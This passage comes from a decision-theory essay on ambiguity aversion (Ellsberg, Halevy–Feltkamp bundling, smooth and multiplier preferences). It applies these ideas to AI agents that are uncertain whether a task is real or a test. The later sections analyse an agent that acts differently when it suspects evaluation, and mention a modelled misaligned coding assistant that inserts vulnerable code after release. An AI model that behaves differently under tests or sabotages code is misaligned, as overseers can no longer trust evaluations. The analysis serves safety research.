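The unknown urns need not have the same composition. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the chosen colour in two unknown urns, each averaging one half under the agent's prior. Let c be their covariance, which is positive if a high share in one urn makes a high share in the other more likely. The chance of winning both bets is the average of p₁ × p₂, or ¼ + c. The chance of winning neither is also ¼ + c, which leaves ½ − 2c for winning exactly one. Halevy and Feltkamp conclude that positive correlation is enough to make the unknown urns a mean-preserving spread of the known ones.

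The difference in expected utility between the known and unknown urns is then

c × [2u(1) − u(0) − u(2)].

The covariance c measures how much of the agent's uncertainty the two bets share. The bracketed expression measures the agent's risk aversion over the two prizes. For two urns with the same composition and a uniform prior, c is 1/12, so the agent with square-root utility loses 0.586/12, or about 0.049, by taking the unknown urns. If the correlation between the urns were only 0.3, the loss would be about 0.015.

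If the contents of the unknown urns are independent, c is zero and the agent is indifferent between known and unknown urns, however little it knows about either unknown urn. If one unknown urn mirrors the other, with a red ball for every black ball in the other, c is −1/12. The chance of winning exactly one bet then rises to 2/3, and the square-root agent prefers the unknown urns, with an expected utility of 0.902 against 0.854 for the known ones. A risk-averse Bayesian therefore avoids unknown odds only when they make several of its bets more likely to lose together.

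Halevy and Feltkamp think many ordinary decisions have this structure. Someone who buys a used car has to take on the repair costs of all its parts together, and each part's chance of failing depends on the state of the car, including how previous owners treated it. A buyer who knew the state of the car would face only the ordinary chance of mechanical failure, but one who doesn't know it also faces the possibility that every part is in poor condition.

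A risk-neutral agent values the second prize as much as the first, so the bracketed expression is zero and the agent is indifferent between the urns for any prior and any correlation. For a risk-loving agent the expression is negative, so the agent prefers the unknown urns. For example, if utility is the square of the number of prizes, expected utility is 1.5 for the known urns and about 1.67 for the unknown ones. Halevy and Feltkamp can therefore explain why some people prefer unknown odds, as Ellsberg also described. But their account ties attitudes to unknown odds closely to attitudes to risk. A maxmin agent with linear utility still avoids the unknown urn, whereas a risk-neutral Bayesian never has a reason to, even if it bundles its decisions.

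For most utility functions, the size of a bundle affects attitudes to risk even when the odds are known. Halevy and Feltkamp point out an exception: an agent with exponential utility values two independent gambles with known odds at exactly twice the value of one. With u(x) = −e⁻ˣ and prizes of one unit, a single bet has a certainty equivalent of 0.380, whether the urn is known or unknown. Two bets have a certainty equivalent of 0.760 on the known urns but 0.691 on the unknown urns, and the whole difference comes from the shared unknown odds.

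### The three-colour urn

Ellsberg's other problem, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, gives the same result. Halevy and Feltkamp analyze it in their working paper, again with two draws from urns of the same composition. The agent treats the share of black balls as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2/3.

| Bet | No wins | One win | Two wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 12/27 | 12/27 | 3/27 |
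| Black | 13/27 | 10/27 | 4/27 |
| Black or yellow | 3/27 | 12/27 | 12/27 |
| Red or yellow | 4/27 | 10/27 | 13/27 |

The bets on red and black have the same average, but the bet on black is more spread out, so a risk-averse agent bets on red. The bets on "black or yellow" and "red or yellow" also have the same average, but the bet on "red or yellow" is more spread out, so the agent chooses "black or yellow". Many people gave Ellsberg these two answers.

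These choices violate the sure-thing principle for a single draw but not for two. Suppose one drawn ball is yellow and the other red. Adding yellow to the winning colours raises the total for the bet on red from one prize to two, and the total for the bet on black from none to one. The sure-thing principle does not apply to this change because it alters the payoffs in a case where the two bets differ.

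### The general theorem

Halevy and Feltkamp extend the result beyond urns to any options that yield lotteries, which may depend on the state of the world. If option f yields the lottery f(s) in state s, the bundle f₍₂₎ pays the total of two independent draws from f(s), with the same state for both. In the urn problem, the state is the composition of the urns.

Their Theorem 1 compares two options, f and g, for which one lottery first-order dominates the other in every state where f and g yield different lotteries. A lottery first-order dominates another if, for any amount of money, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that amount, and for some amount a better chance. Everyone who prefers more money to less will choose the dominant lottery. It may be f's lottery in some states and g's in others.

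Suppose f and g meet this condition, and a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between the bundles f₍₂₎ and g₍₂₎. According to the theorem, the agent then prefers a bundled mixture of the two options to either bundle. In the mixture, each draw comes from f with probability α and from g with probability 1 − α, for any α strictly between 0 and 1.

Gilboa and Schmeidler adopted a preference for mixing, called uncertainty aversion, as an axiom for maxmin agents. For bundles, a Bayesian's preference for mixing is strict and follows from risk aversion, so it does not have to be assumed.

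In the proof, the mixture's two draws both come from f with probability α², both from g with probability (1 − α)², and one from each with probability 2α(1 − α). The agent is indifferent between f₍₂₎ and g₍₂₎, so the cases where both draws come from the same option make the mixture neither better nor worse. The mixture is therefore better exactly when one draw from each option is better than two draws from the same option.

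To show that it is, take a state in which f's lottery dominates g's. One can turn g's lottery into f's by moving bits of probability from lower amounts to higher ones. Suppose that one bit moves from a up to b, and another from c up to d. Comparing two draws from the same option with one draw from each then comes down to comparing these two gambles, for every such pair of moves:

- two draws from the same option: an even chance of a + c or b + d
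- one draw from each: an even chance of a + d or b + c

Both gambles have the same average, but the one between a + c and b + d is riskier because those are the lowest and highest of the four totals. For every pair of moves in every state, one draw from each is better, and summing over all the pairs proves the theorem.

With the unknown urns, f can be the bet on red and g the bet on black. If 80 per cent of the balls are red, one bet on each colour wins exactly once with probability 0.68, compared with 0.32 for two bets on the same colour, chosen by a coin toss. An inequality that Komisarski and Rajba discuss extends this step to larger bundles. If one urn has a share x of red balls and another has a share y, drawing n balls from each is never riskier than tossing a coin to choose one urn and drawing all 2n from it.

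When α is one half, each bet in the mixture wins with probability one half whatever the urns contain, so the mixture is as good as the known urns. A smaller amount of mixing also helps. In Halevy and Feltkamp's working paper, the chance of winning nothing, which equals the chance of winning twice, is (α² − α + 1)/3 under the uniform prior. This falls from 0.333 without mixing to 0.303 when α = 0.1. The agent must randomise separately for each draw, because using one coin toss for both would mean betting twice on the same colour, which gains nothing.

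### When neither option dominates

The dominance condition always holds for bets on the same prize, because in any state the bet with the higher chance of winning dominates. It can fail when lotteries have more than two possible payoffs. Halevy and Feltkamp give an example with two equally likely states:

| | State s | State t |
|---|---|---|
| Option f | 3 or 2, at even odds | 4 or 1, at even odds |
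| Option g | 4 or 1, at even odds | 3 or 2, at even odds |

One lottery has the better top payoff and the other has the better bottom payoff, so neither dominates. Both pay 2.5 on average, so the unknown state affects only how much the payoffs vary. The options are symmetric, so the agent is indifferent between them.

Whether the agent prefers the half-and-half mixture now depends on its utility function. Suppose first that utility equals money up to 3 and stays at 3 above that. The bundle f₍₂₎ has an expected utility of 2.875 and the bundled mixture has 2.9375, so the agent prefers to mix. Now suppose that utility equals money up to 3, rises half as fast between 3 and 5, and stays at 4 above 5. The bundle f₍₂₎ then has an expected utility of 3.6875 and the bundled mixture has about 3.656, so the agent prefers not to mix.

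Both utility functions are concave, so a risk-averse Bayesian may or may not avoid the unknown odds when the dominance condition fails. The second agent shows that risk aversion and bundling together do not always produce ambiguity aversion. They do when the unknown affects which option is better. When it affects only how variable the results are, the agent's choice depends on features of the utility function other than concavity. Halevy and Feltkamp left the exact condition separating the two outcomes for later research.

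### How much the agent will give up

Halevy and Feltkamp measure how strongly agents prefer known odds by reducing the number of red balls in the known urns until no agent would still bet on red there.

With 42 red balls in each known urn, two bets on red win nothing with probability 0.3364, once with probability 0.4872 and twice with probability 0.1764. Under the uniform prior, the unknown urns give a slightly smaller chance of winning nothing, 0.333, and a much larger chance of winning twice. Every agent that likes money therefore prefers the unknown urns, however much it dislikes risk. With 43 red balls, the chance of winning nothing falls to 0.3249, and an agent that cares about little except avoiding that outcome could choose the known urns. The uncertainty premium, as Halevy and Feltkamp call it, is therefore at most about 8 percentage points. Two bets pay $84 on average with 42 red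 balls in each urn and $100 with the unknown urns, so the premium is at most $16.

A different symmetric prior can raise the limit. In the most extreme case, the agent is sure that the unknown urns are all one colour but has no idea which, so it has an even chance of winning both bets or neither. If the known urns have 29 red balls, it loses both bets slightly more than half of the time (0.71² = 0.504), so the unknown urns are still better for everyone, but this is no longer true with 30 red balls. The limit for two draws and any symmetric prior is therefore 21 percentage points.

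Most risk-averse agents have premiums well below the limits of 8 points under the uniform prior and 21 under the extreme prior. Under the uniform prior, the square-root agent would give up the known urns if fewer than about 46.6 per cent of their balls were red, a premium of 3.4 points. Its premium under the extreme prior is about 10 points. Only an agent that gains nothing from a second prize gets close to the limits.

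Maxmin agents can have much larger premiums, up to 30 points for one that considers every p from 0.2 to 0.8 and up to 50 for one that considers every p from 0 to 1. With a bundle of two bets, a risk-averse Bayesian thus prefers known odds, as a maxmin agent does, but often much less strongly. Larger bundles allow the Bayesian a larger premium.

Because the premium is small, the Bayesian avoids the unknown urns only when its estimate is close to one half. Suppose the variance of p stays at 1/12, its value under the uniform prior, while the mean moves away from one half. The square-root agent prefers the known urns to betting on either colour in the unknown urns only while the mean is between about 0.465 and 0.535. At 0.55, it bets on the more likely colour in the unknown urns. An AI agent with even modest evidence about whether its tasks are real would therefore often take the real option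 or the test option, even though the two tasks depend on the same unknown.

### Hazen's policy maker and Schneeweiss's repeated draws

Others had already connected Ellsberg's pattern with repetition. Halevy and Feltkamp credit Gordon Hazen, who showed in 1992 that a risk-averse policy maker who maximises expected utility will avoid the unknown urn when facing Ellsberg's problem more than once. They also credit Schneeweiss's *Resolving the Ellsberg Paradox by Assuming that People Evaluate Repetitive Sampling* (1999), which he finished before learning of their unpublished paper. Hazen and Schneeweiss treated only Ellsberg's examples and used particular forms of utility, while Halevy and Feltkamp's theorem covers a much wider class of options and every concave utility function.

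Schneeweiss looks at the agent's average gain over n draws. If the prize is one unit and x is the average gain, his agent has the utility function

u(x) = (1 + a)x − ax²,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and a larger a means more risk aversion. The expected utility of such a function depends only on the mean and variance of x. For the known urn, the variance is 1/(4n), which shrinks towards zero as the draws accumulate. For the unknown urn, with V for the variance of p under a symmetric prior, it is 1/(4n) + V × (1 − 1/n), which approaches V. By the law of large numbers, the agent becomes almost certain of winning half of its bets on the known urn. Its average gain from the unknown urn remains as uncertain as p itself.

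An agent that cares about the average gain therefore loses a × V × (1 − 1/n) in expected utility by choosing the unknown urn. This loss is zero for one draw, half of a × V for two, and close to its upper limit, a × V, for many.

Schneeweiss also varies the share of red balls in the three-colour urn. As red becomes rarer, his agent eventually switches from betting on red to betting on black, at a point that depends on a and V. Ellsberg had expected people to do this, but an agent that considers only the worst possible composition would never switch, because there might be no black balls. With a uniform prior, a very large number of draws and a = 1, Schneeweiss's agent switches when red makes up about 31.4 per cent of the balls, while a risk-neutral agent would switch at 33.3 per cent.

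These results all assume that the agent picks one bet and keeps to it. Halevy and Feltkamp acknowledge that an agent free to learn between draws, or to alternate between red and black, could do better. They and Schneeweiss also have to explain why people would think of several draws when the experimenter has promised only one. Schneeweiss concedes that this would be a mistake, but he thinks it is understandable because in practice a decision often commits people to a long series of results.

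His example is an investor choosing between two firms. An established firm's profits vary from year to year around a known average. A new firm will earn almost the same profit every year, but nobody knows yet how much. Suppose both firms have an expected yearly profit of 100. The established firm's yearly profit has a standard deviation of 30, and the investor's uncertainty about the new firm's constant profit has a standard deviation of 20. Over one year, the new firm is the safer investment. Over nine years, the established firm's good and bad years partly cancel out, so the standard deviation of its average profit falls to 10, while the new firm's remains 20. The investor cannot avoid the loss by selling after a bad first year, because by then every buyer knows that the new firm's profits are low.

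## How risk aversion approaches worst-case reasoning

With a bundle of two bets, the square-root agent had only a weak preference for known odds, equivalent to a few percentage points in the share of red balls. Larger bundles can make the preference much stronger, and for some utility functions it approaches that of a maxmin agent. Whether this happens depends on how the agent's risk aversion changes as the total at stake grows.

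### A large bundle as a bet on the proportion

Suppose one choice applies to n tasks. Each task has the same unknown chance p of being real, and the tasks are independent given p. The agent takes the real option, which pays 1 for each real task. As n grows, the average payoff per task converges to p, as in Schneeweiss's repeated draws, so only the uncertainty about p remains.

Let p be 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. A large bundle then pays close to 0.2n or close to 0.8n, and for the square-root agent the expected utility is close to

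½ × √(0.2n) + ½ × √(0.8n) = √n × (½√0.2 + ½√0.8) ≈ √n × 0.671.

Since 0.671 is the square root of 0.45, the agent values the bundle at about 0.45 per task, compared with about 0.5 per task for a large bundle with known odds of one half. The concave function of money in effect acts as a concave function of p.

*Model Uncertainty* (Marinacci, 2015) describes how uncertainty about a parameter can be understood concretely as uncertainty about the long-run frequency in a series of draws. For an agent with a large bundle, p is the share of its tasks that will turn out to be real.

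### The smooth ambiguity model

Some agents apply a concave function to the possible odds even when they face a single problem. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, describe an agent that values an option f at

V(f) = Σ μ(p) × φ(E_p[u(f)]).

Here μ(p) is the agent's prior probability that p is the true chance, and E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f if p is the true chance. The agent calculates the expected utility under each possible p, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed values. If φ is a straight line, the agent behaves as a Bayesian. If φ is concave, the agent dislikes spread in its possible expected utilities, and Klibanoff and colleagues call such an agent ambiguity averse.

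With a single task, a linear u, a square-root φ, and p equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8, the real and test options each have a value of ½√0.2 + ½√0.8, or 0.671. The coin option has a value of √0.5, or 0.707, so the smooth ambiguity agent takes the coin. It values the real option the same as a known chance of 0.45, which is also the value per task that the square-root Bayesian approaches in a large bundle. The Bayesian needs only a concave utility function and many tasks to reach this figure, whereas the smooth ambiguity agent needs a special attitude to unknown odds.

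In their working paper, Klibanoff and colleagues derive the formula from three assumptions:

- The agent maximises expected utility when it knows the odds, and these choices reveal u.
- It also maximises expected utility when it bets on which set of odds is the true one. These choices reveal the prior μ and a second utility function, v.
- It treats any option as a bet on the odds that pays, for each possible p, the option's certainty equivalent under that p.

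The function φ converts u into v, and it is concave when v is more sharply curved than u. An ambiguity-averse agent is therefore more averse to risk about which odds are true than to risk at given odds. Unlike the Bayesian with a bundle, the agent also violates the reduction of compound lotteries unless φ is a straight line, because the agent does not treat a two-stage lottery as equal to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities.

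Klibanoff and colleagues stress that their formula, unlike the maxmin one, separates an agent's beliefs, μ, from its attitude to not knowing the odds, φ. Marinacci adds that one could therefore measure a person's φ with urns in a laboratory and use it to predict their choices about investments or insurance. This would not work for a Bayesian that imitates ambiguity aversion, because its apparent φ depends on how many problems the choice settles. An observer who measured φ on choices that settle two problems would badly underestimate the agent's caution when a choice settles a hundred.

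In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) give the smooth model another axiomatic foundation and study the case where the agent believes that data could eventually reveal the true odds. An agent with a large bundle believes this about p, although the evidence arrives too late to change its choice.

### Maxmin as the extreme case

A more sharply curved φ gives more weight to the unfavourable odds. Suppose that φ(y) = −e^(−λy), where λ measures ambiguity aversion. Converted back into units of utility, the value of an option is

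−(1/λ) × ln(Σ μ(p) × e^(−λU(p))),

where U(p) stands for the option's expected utility under p. As λ grows, the largest term in the sum, which belongs to the lowest U(p), dominates all the others. If the worst p has prior probability m, the value lies between the lowest U(p) and that figure plus ln(1/m)/λ. The second part shrinks to nothing, leaving the maxmin value.

For the real option with linear u, this agent's value is 0.456 at λ = 1 and 0.207 at λ = 100, and it tends to 0.2 as λ grows. In the limit, the prior matters only through its support, the set of values of p that it does not rule out. Marinacci describes the prior here as sorting the possibilities into those that are in and those that are out, with no finer judgement of their likelihood. An agent that gives p = 0.2 a prior probability of 1 per cent has the same limiting value as one that gives it 99 per cent.

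Marinacci also points out that extreme risk aversion leads to worst-case reasoning. An extremely risk-averse agent judges each option by its worst outcome, whatever the probability. It values the coin option at 0 because the coin might fail, so it has no preference for known odds over unknown ones. An agent resembles a maxmin agent only if it is pessimistic about unknown odds while still giving ordinary weight to outcomes whose odds it knows.

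### Exponential utility in a growing bundle

With the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x), a Bayesian facing a bundle behaves exactly like a smooth ambiguity agent facing a single problem. This function has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that adding a fixed sum to every payoff never changes the agent's choice between gambles. The calculation that follows is new and combines Halevy and Feltkamp's bundles with a formula of Marinacci's.

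For one task with chance p, the average of e^(−x) is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × e^(−1) = 1 − 0.632p.

Given p, the results of the n tasks are independent, so the average of e^(−x) for their total is this number raised to the power n. The expected utility of the bundle is therefore

−[½ × (1 − 0.632 × 0.2)ⁿ + ½ × (1 − 0.632 × 0.8)ⁿ] = −[½ × 0.874ⁿ + ½ × 0.494ⁿ].

Marinacci's formula for a smooth ambiguity agent with exponential u and v gives the same expression if v(x) = −e^(−nx). So a Bayesian with n tasks acts as if it were n times as risk averse about uncertainty in p as it is about a gamble with known odds.

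Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the certainty equivalent per task. The table compares it with the known odds of the coin option and with the corresponding figures for the square-root agent.

| Tasks in the bundle | Exponential utility, unknown odds | Exponential utility, known odds | Square-root utility, unknown odds | Square-root utility, known odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.380 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
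| 2 | 0.343 | 0.380 | 0.321 | 0.364 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.380 | 0.423 | 0.486 |
| 100 | 0.142 | 0.380 | 0.448 | 0.499 |
| Limit | 0.135 | 0.380 | 0.450 | 0.500 |

The limit of 0.135 is the certainty equivalent of a single task when p is known to be 0.2. It is also the value per task for a maxmin agent that has the same exponential utility function and considers 0.2 and 0.8 possible. The Bayesian approaches this limit for the same reason as the smooth ambiguity agent. As n grows, 0.494ⁿ becomes negligible compared with 0.874ⁿ, so the favourable value of p has almost no effect on theَresult. The Bayesian's value per task is then about 0.135 + ln(2)/n, where the second term is roughly 0.007 with 100 tasks.

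The premium for known odds grows with the size of the bundle. In a bundle of two tasks, the agent would give up the coin option if the coin's chance of paying fell below 0.459, a premium of about 4 percentage points. With 10 tasks the premium is about 21 points, and with 100 it is 29, close to the maxmin agent's 30.

The agent can now be this cautious even when its estimate is far from one half. Suppose it gives p = 0.8 a probability of 99 per cent and p = 0.2 only 1 per cent. For one task, it values the real option at 0.697, far above the coin's 0.380. But for 100 tasks, it values the real option at 0.181 per task, and it prefers the coin in any bundle of 19 tasks or more. With a uniform prior over all values of p, the real option's value falls to 0.042 per task in a bundle of 100 and approaches zero as the bundle grows. Zero is also the value for a maxmin agent that rules out no value of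 p.

### How the total affects risk aversion

The square-root agent's value per task rises towards 0.45 and never comes near the worst case of 0.2. Its relative risk aversion is constant, so multiplying every payoff by 100 also multiplies its certainty equivalents by 100. An even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 is worth 0.45 to this agent, and an even chance of 20 or 80 is worth 45. Adding tasks makes the uncertainty about p larger in absolute terms, but this doesn't make the agent value each task less.

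More risk-averse functions of the same type lower the limit, but it stays above 0.2. The limit is 0.4 for logarithmic utility and 0.32 for u(x) = −1/x, provided the agent starts with a little money so that its total is never zero.

With exponential utility, an agent's caution depends heavily on the scale of the gamble. It values an even chance of 0.2 or 0.8 at 0.456, close to the average of 0.5, but it values an even chance of 20 or 80 at only 20.7. The odds are known in both cases, so its near-worst-case behaviour in the second is not a special response to ignorance. A maxmin agent with linear utility would value the second gamble at 50.

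Anyone who uses this utility function to make a Bayesian agent act like a maxmin agent over 100 tasks must also accept its extreme caution about large gambles at known odds. Weaker exponential risk aversion makes the agent less cautious about small bundles, but the extreme caution returns as bundles grow. With u(x) = −e^(−0.1x), the agent values a single coin option at 0.488, so it is nearly risk neutral about one task. It values the real option at 0.261 per task in a bundle of 100 and at 0.199 in a bundle of 1,000.

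Utility functions between these two types can lead to a different worst case. With u(x) = −e^(−√x), relative risk aversion grows without limit as the total rises, but absolute risk aversion falls toward zero. The value per task is about 0.205 with 10,000 tasks and tends to 0.2 as the number of tasks grows. This limit equals the value for a maxmin agent with linear utility, because chance variation at a given p no longer affects the value per task.

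### The assumptions behind the match

A Bayesian therefore approaches maxmin behaviour only if its relative risk aversion keeps rising as its total grows, which concave utility alone doesn't guarantee. The bundle must also be large enough for the agent's risk aversion to outweigh its prior. The less likely the agent thinks the worst p is, the more tasks the bundle needs.

The tasks must also share the same unknown. If 100 tasks fall into 50 pairs, each with its own independent p, the exponential agent values the real option at 0.343 per task, the same as with two tasks. The total number of tasks makes no difference when few of them share the same unknown. The agent must also care about the total payoff from all the tasks, and it must commit before it learns anything about p from the results.

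Even then, the match depends on fixed stakes. In their published abstract, Klibanoff and colleagues contrast the smooth indifference curves of their model with the kinked ones of the maxmin rule, and the difference appears when agents can choose how much to bet. In Marinacci's example of a financial asset, a risk-neutral maxmin agent neither buys nor sells at any price between the asset's lowest and highest expected values, whereas a smooth agent trades less and less as its ambiguity aversion increases.

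Suppose a ticket costs 0.45 and pays 1 if the task is real, and the agent may buy any fraction of a ticket but must buy the same fraction for every task. A maxmin agent that thinks p is 0.2 or 0.8 buys nothing. The exponential Bayesian gives the ticket an average value of 0.5, so it buys about 0.2 of a ticket for a single task. In a bundle of 100, it buys about 0.0055 of a ticket per task, or 0.55 in all. It buys some fraction however large the bundle is, because a small enough stake carries almost no risk. Both agents refuse whole tickets, but they choose differently when they can buy smaller stakes.

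### Exponential utility as doubt about the probabilities

Exponential utility is also connected with worst-case reasoning through an identity that holds for a single problem and needs no bundle. Let q be the agent's probability distribution and r any alternative to it. The relative entropy of r with respect to q,

R(r‖q) = Σ r(s) × ln(r(s)/q(s)),

measures how far r departs from q. It is zero if they are the same and grows as they move apart. For a gamble f, the identity is

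−ln(E_q[e^(−f)]) = min over r of {E_r[f] + R(r‖q)}.

The left side is the certainty equivalent for an agent who has exponential utility and fully trusts q. The right side is the value for an agent who has linear utility and considers every possible distribution, but adds a penalty that grows with the distribution's distance from q.

The proof constructs the least favourable distribution, r*, by multiplying each q(s) by e^(−f(s)) and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. This makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely. Substituting r* into the definition of relative entropy shows that, for any r,

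E_r[f] + R(r‖q) = −ln(E_q[e^(−f)]) + R(r‖r*).

The last term is never negative and is zero when r equals r*, so the minimum is the certainty equivalent.

For example, if a bet pays 1 or 0 at even odds, multiplying the chance of winning by e^(−1) and rescaling reduces it from 0.5 to 0.269. The bet then pays 0.269 on average. The relative entropy between the two sets of odds is 0.111, and 0.269 + 0.111 = 0.380, the certainty equivalent in the first row of the table.

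The identity also explains why the bundle approaches maxmin. For a large bundle, the least favourable distribution moves nearly all of the prior's weight from p = 0.8 to p = 0.2. The penalty for this is ln(2), or 0.693, and it is the same for a bundle of any size because there is only one p. It also lowers the chance of winning each task from 0.2 to 0.084, at a further penalty of 0.051 per task. The value per task is then

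0.084 + 0.051 + 0.693/n = 0.135 + 0.693/n.

With 100 tasks, the penalty for changing the prior is less than 0.007 per task, so the prior offers hardly any protection against the worst p.

### Telling risk aversion from distrust of a model

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced the penalised rule for agents that have a best guess about the odds but do not fully trust it. In its general form, the rule values f at

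min over r of {E_r[u(f)] + θ × R(r‖q)},

where a larger θ means more trust in q. Economists call these multiplier preferences, and they belong to the variational family described earlier. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, shows that they are also a form of second-order expected utility, in which the agent averages a function φ of its utilities using one distribution. Here φ(u) = −e^(−u/θ). He proves that multiplier preferences are exactly the overlap of the two families, and that Savage's sure-thing principle picks them out from the other variational preferences.

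As a result, we cannot tell from an agent's bets on events without given odds whether it dislikes risk or distrusts its model. Suppose one agent has exponential utility and fully trusts its estimate that a task is real with probability one half, while another has linear utility, the same estimate and θ = 1. Both value the real option at 0.380, and they agree about every other bet on whether the task is real.

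Strzalecki separates the two explanations by using two sources of uncertainty, events with no given odds and lotteries with objective odds. Distrust of q has no effect on an objective lottery, so the agent with linear utility values the coin option at 0.5, while the agent with exponential utility values it at 0.380. Only the distrustful agent prefers the coin to both the real option and the test option in a single problem, so multiplier preferences can reproduce Ellsberg's pattern.

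Bundles make this comparison harder to interpret. With two tasks, the trusting agent also prefers the coin, at 0.380 per task against 0.343. An observer who didn't know the agent was considering two tasks might mistake this preference for distrust of the model. Strzalecki's method therefore distinguishes the explanations only when the observer knows how many tasks the agent believes its choice will decide.

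### An agent that learns how well its models fit

An agent unsure whether p is 0.2 or 0.8 may also doubt that p is either value, or that the tasks are independent. Hansen and Sargent call such flaws in an agent's models misspecification. The agent's prior over 0.2 and 0.8 does not account for them.

Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that makes a choice repeatedly and adjusts its caution to the evidence. The agent has a prior over a set of models and updates it by Bayes' rule. It values each action by applying the penalised rule around every model, with the penalty multiplied by 1/λ, and averaging the results. A larger λ reduces the penalty for departing from the models and so makes the agent more cautious. The agent sets λ according to how much better an unrestricted alternative explains its observations than its best model does.

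If the agent's models include the correct account of what its long-run action produces, and a good fit drives λ to zero, any action on which it settles maximises expected utility under its beliefs about that action. If the models are wrong, the result depends on how severely it judges them:

- A lenient agent attributes too much of the poor fit to chance. It ends up maximising expected utility under its best-fitting models, even though they are wrong.
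- An agent that sets λ in proportion to the average lack of fit per observation remains moderately cautious. It follows the penalised rule around its best-fitting models, a form of what economists call robust control.
- A demanding agent treats small failures as serious ones and ends up with maxmin preferences.

Lanzani gives an example in which the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out. A correct bet pays 1, a wrong one costs 1, and staying out pays 0. The true chance of heads is 0.6, but the agent considers only 0.9 and 0.4. Because 0.4 fits the evidence better, an ordinary Bayesian eventually always bets on tails and loses 0.2 a round on average. A demanding agent stays out, and so does one that uses the average lack of fit, if it is sensitive enough. Under the model with a 0.4 chance of heads, betting on tails has a negative robust value once λ exceeds ln(1.5), or about 0.405.

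Lanzani proves that, under certain conditions, the rule based on average lack of fit can be tuned so that the agent gets nearly the payoff it could guarantee itself, and does nearly as well as possible when its models are almost right. In some problems, no rule that is always much more lenient or much more demanding achieves both. One condition is that a single model fits best whatever the agent does, so the result doesn't cover every problem in which actions affect what the agent can learn. Even the balanced agent may keep alternating between a cautious action, which its models explain well, and a bolder one, which exposes their flaws.

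The Bayesian with a bundle commits to all its tasks in advance, so each additional task that shares p makes the worst p more important. Lanzani's agent instead chooses again after each result, and if its models are correct, more rounds remove its reason for caution.

The maxmin rule that the demanding agent reaches also covers more possibilities than the limit of a large bundle. It includes every distribution that the agent's models do not make impossible, whereas the bundle's limit includes only the values of p to which the prior gives weight. In the coin example, a maxmin agent that considered only 0.9 and 0.4 as chances of heads would value the bet on heads at −0.2. Lanzani's demanding agent considers every chance of heads and values the bet at −1. A subsidy of 0.5 on heads would persuade the first agent to bet but not the second.

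## Whether an AI's many runs amount to one decision

A risk-averse Bayesian avoids unknown odds only when one choice settles several bets. Halevy and Feltkamp had people in mind, who buy whole cars and take on all their repair bills at once. An AI agent usually faces one task at a time, but its developers may run it thousands of times on tasks that look alike. If those runs form a bundle, an ordinary risk-averse AI has a reason to prefer known odds to unknown odds about whether its tasks are real. The argument needs five premises:

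1. One policy, a rule fixed in advance, governs many runs.
2. The runs share an unknown, such as the share of such tasks that are real.
3. The agent's utility is a concave function of its total payoff over the runs.
4. The agent cannot assign different options to different runs.
5. The agent evaluates its policy in advance, not from inside one run.

### One policy for many runs

The idea that one decision-maker can be spread over many separate acts is old in game theory. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, credit it to a 1957 paper by John Isbell. He pictured an organisation whose agents have the same interests and act at different times. Because the organisation may have to keep its instructions simple, or its agents may be unable to communicate, it gives them all the same instruction for a given type of situation.

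An AI system fits this description better than most organisations do. As Chen and colleagues point out, a developer can run identical copies of a system with identical memories. Copies that receive the same input must take each action with the same probability, because their situations are identical. They can still act differently if they choose at random, since each run makes its own random draw.

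Real tasks are rarely identical, though. One request to delete records may name a hospital and another a bakery, and an agent could have a different rule for each. Strictly speaking, a policy covers only the runs that look the same to the agent, which may be few. But one training process shapes a system's responses to all its inputs, so whoever chooses how to train it settles many runs at once, including runs that look different. The premise that many runs amount to one decision is therefore safest when the developer makes the choice.

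### What the runs have to share

Even when runs share a policy, bundling them matters only if they tend to succeed or fail together. A developer's testing schedule can instead make one run succeed when another fails. Suppose a company always tests its system once and then uses it once. An agent that knows this, but can't tell which run it is in, gives its present task an even chance of being real. Over the two runs, the real option pays exactly once, while the coin option may pay twice, once or never. The square-root agent values the sure total at 1 and the coin option's total at about 0.73, so it takes the real option despite its uncertainty about the present task.

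With a fixed schedule, the results are negatively correlated, because if one run is the test, the other must be the real use. The agent avoids the real option only if it is unsure of the schedule. Suppose there are ten runs, and either two or eight of them are real, with equal probability. The real option then pays a total of 2 or 8, which the square-root agent values at 4.5. It values the coin option at about 4.86, so it prefers the coin option.

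The unknown that runs share can also be a fault in the test environment, such as a hidden connection to live systems. Every run in that environment is real if the connection exists and a test if it doesn't. An agent that thinks the two equally likely faces an all-or-nothing bet if it chooses the real option. Over ten runs, the square-root agent values that bet at only 2.5.

The premise therefore holds for only some kinds of doubt. An AI agent could be quite unsure about its current task and still know almost exactly how many of its runs are real.

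### Whether there is a total to be averse about

In Halevy and Feltkamp's model, the payoff from a bundle is the sum of the payoffs from its draws. That is natural for a person, who gets to keep both prizes. But an AI agent that cares only about completing its present task has no reason to add the payoffs from other runs to its own.

Let x₁ and x₂ be the payoffs from two runs. An agent that cares about the total has the utility u(x₁ + x₂), while one that cares about each task separately has, in effect, the utility u(x₁) + u(x₂). The second agent's expected utility from the real option is twice that of a single bet, so it depends only on the average of p, the chance that a task is real. This agent is therefore indifferent between known odds of one half and unknown odds that average one half. Adding more runs or making u more concave doesn't change this, so an agent that cares only about its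 present task can be very risk averse about that task and still have no reason to avoid unknown odds.

A misaligned AI agent that gathers resources for a long-term goal would care about its total across all runs. The misaligned coding assistant in Kovařík and colleagues' model also adds up its gains, receiving one unit for every piece of vulnerable code it delivers after release. But its payoff is proportional to the total, so it is risk neutral, and bundling its runs doesn't make it averse to unknown odds.

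A well-behaved agent might care about the total because the people it works for do. Suppose it wrongly deletes records belonging to 100 customers. Each customer bears only one loss, but the company has to compensate them all, and a loss 100 times as large may hurt it far more than 100 times as much. The agent therefore has a reason to treat its runs as a bundle if it looks after the company's interests, but not if it serves each customer separately. Proposals to train AI systems to be risk averse would supply the concave function, but the argument about bundles would apply only if that function took the total over all runs as its input.

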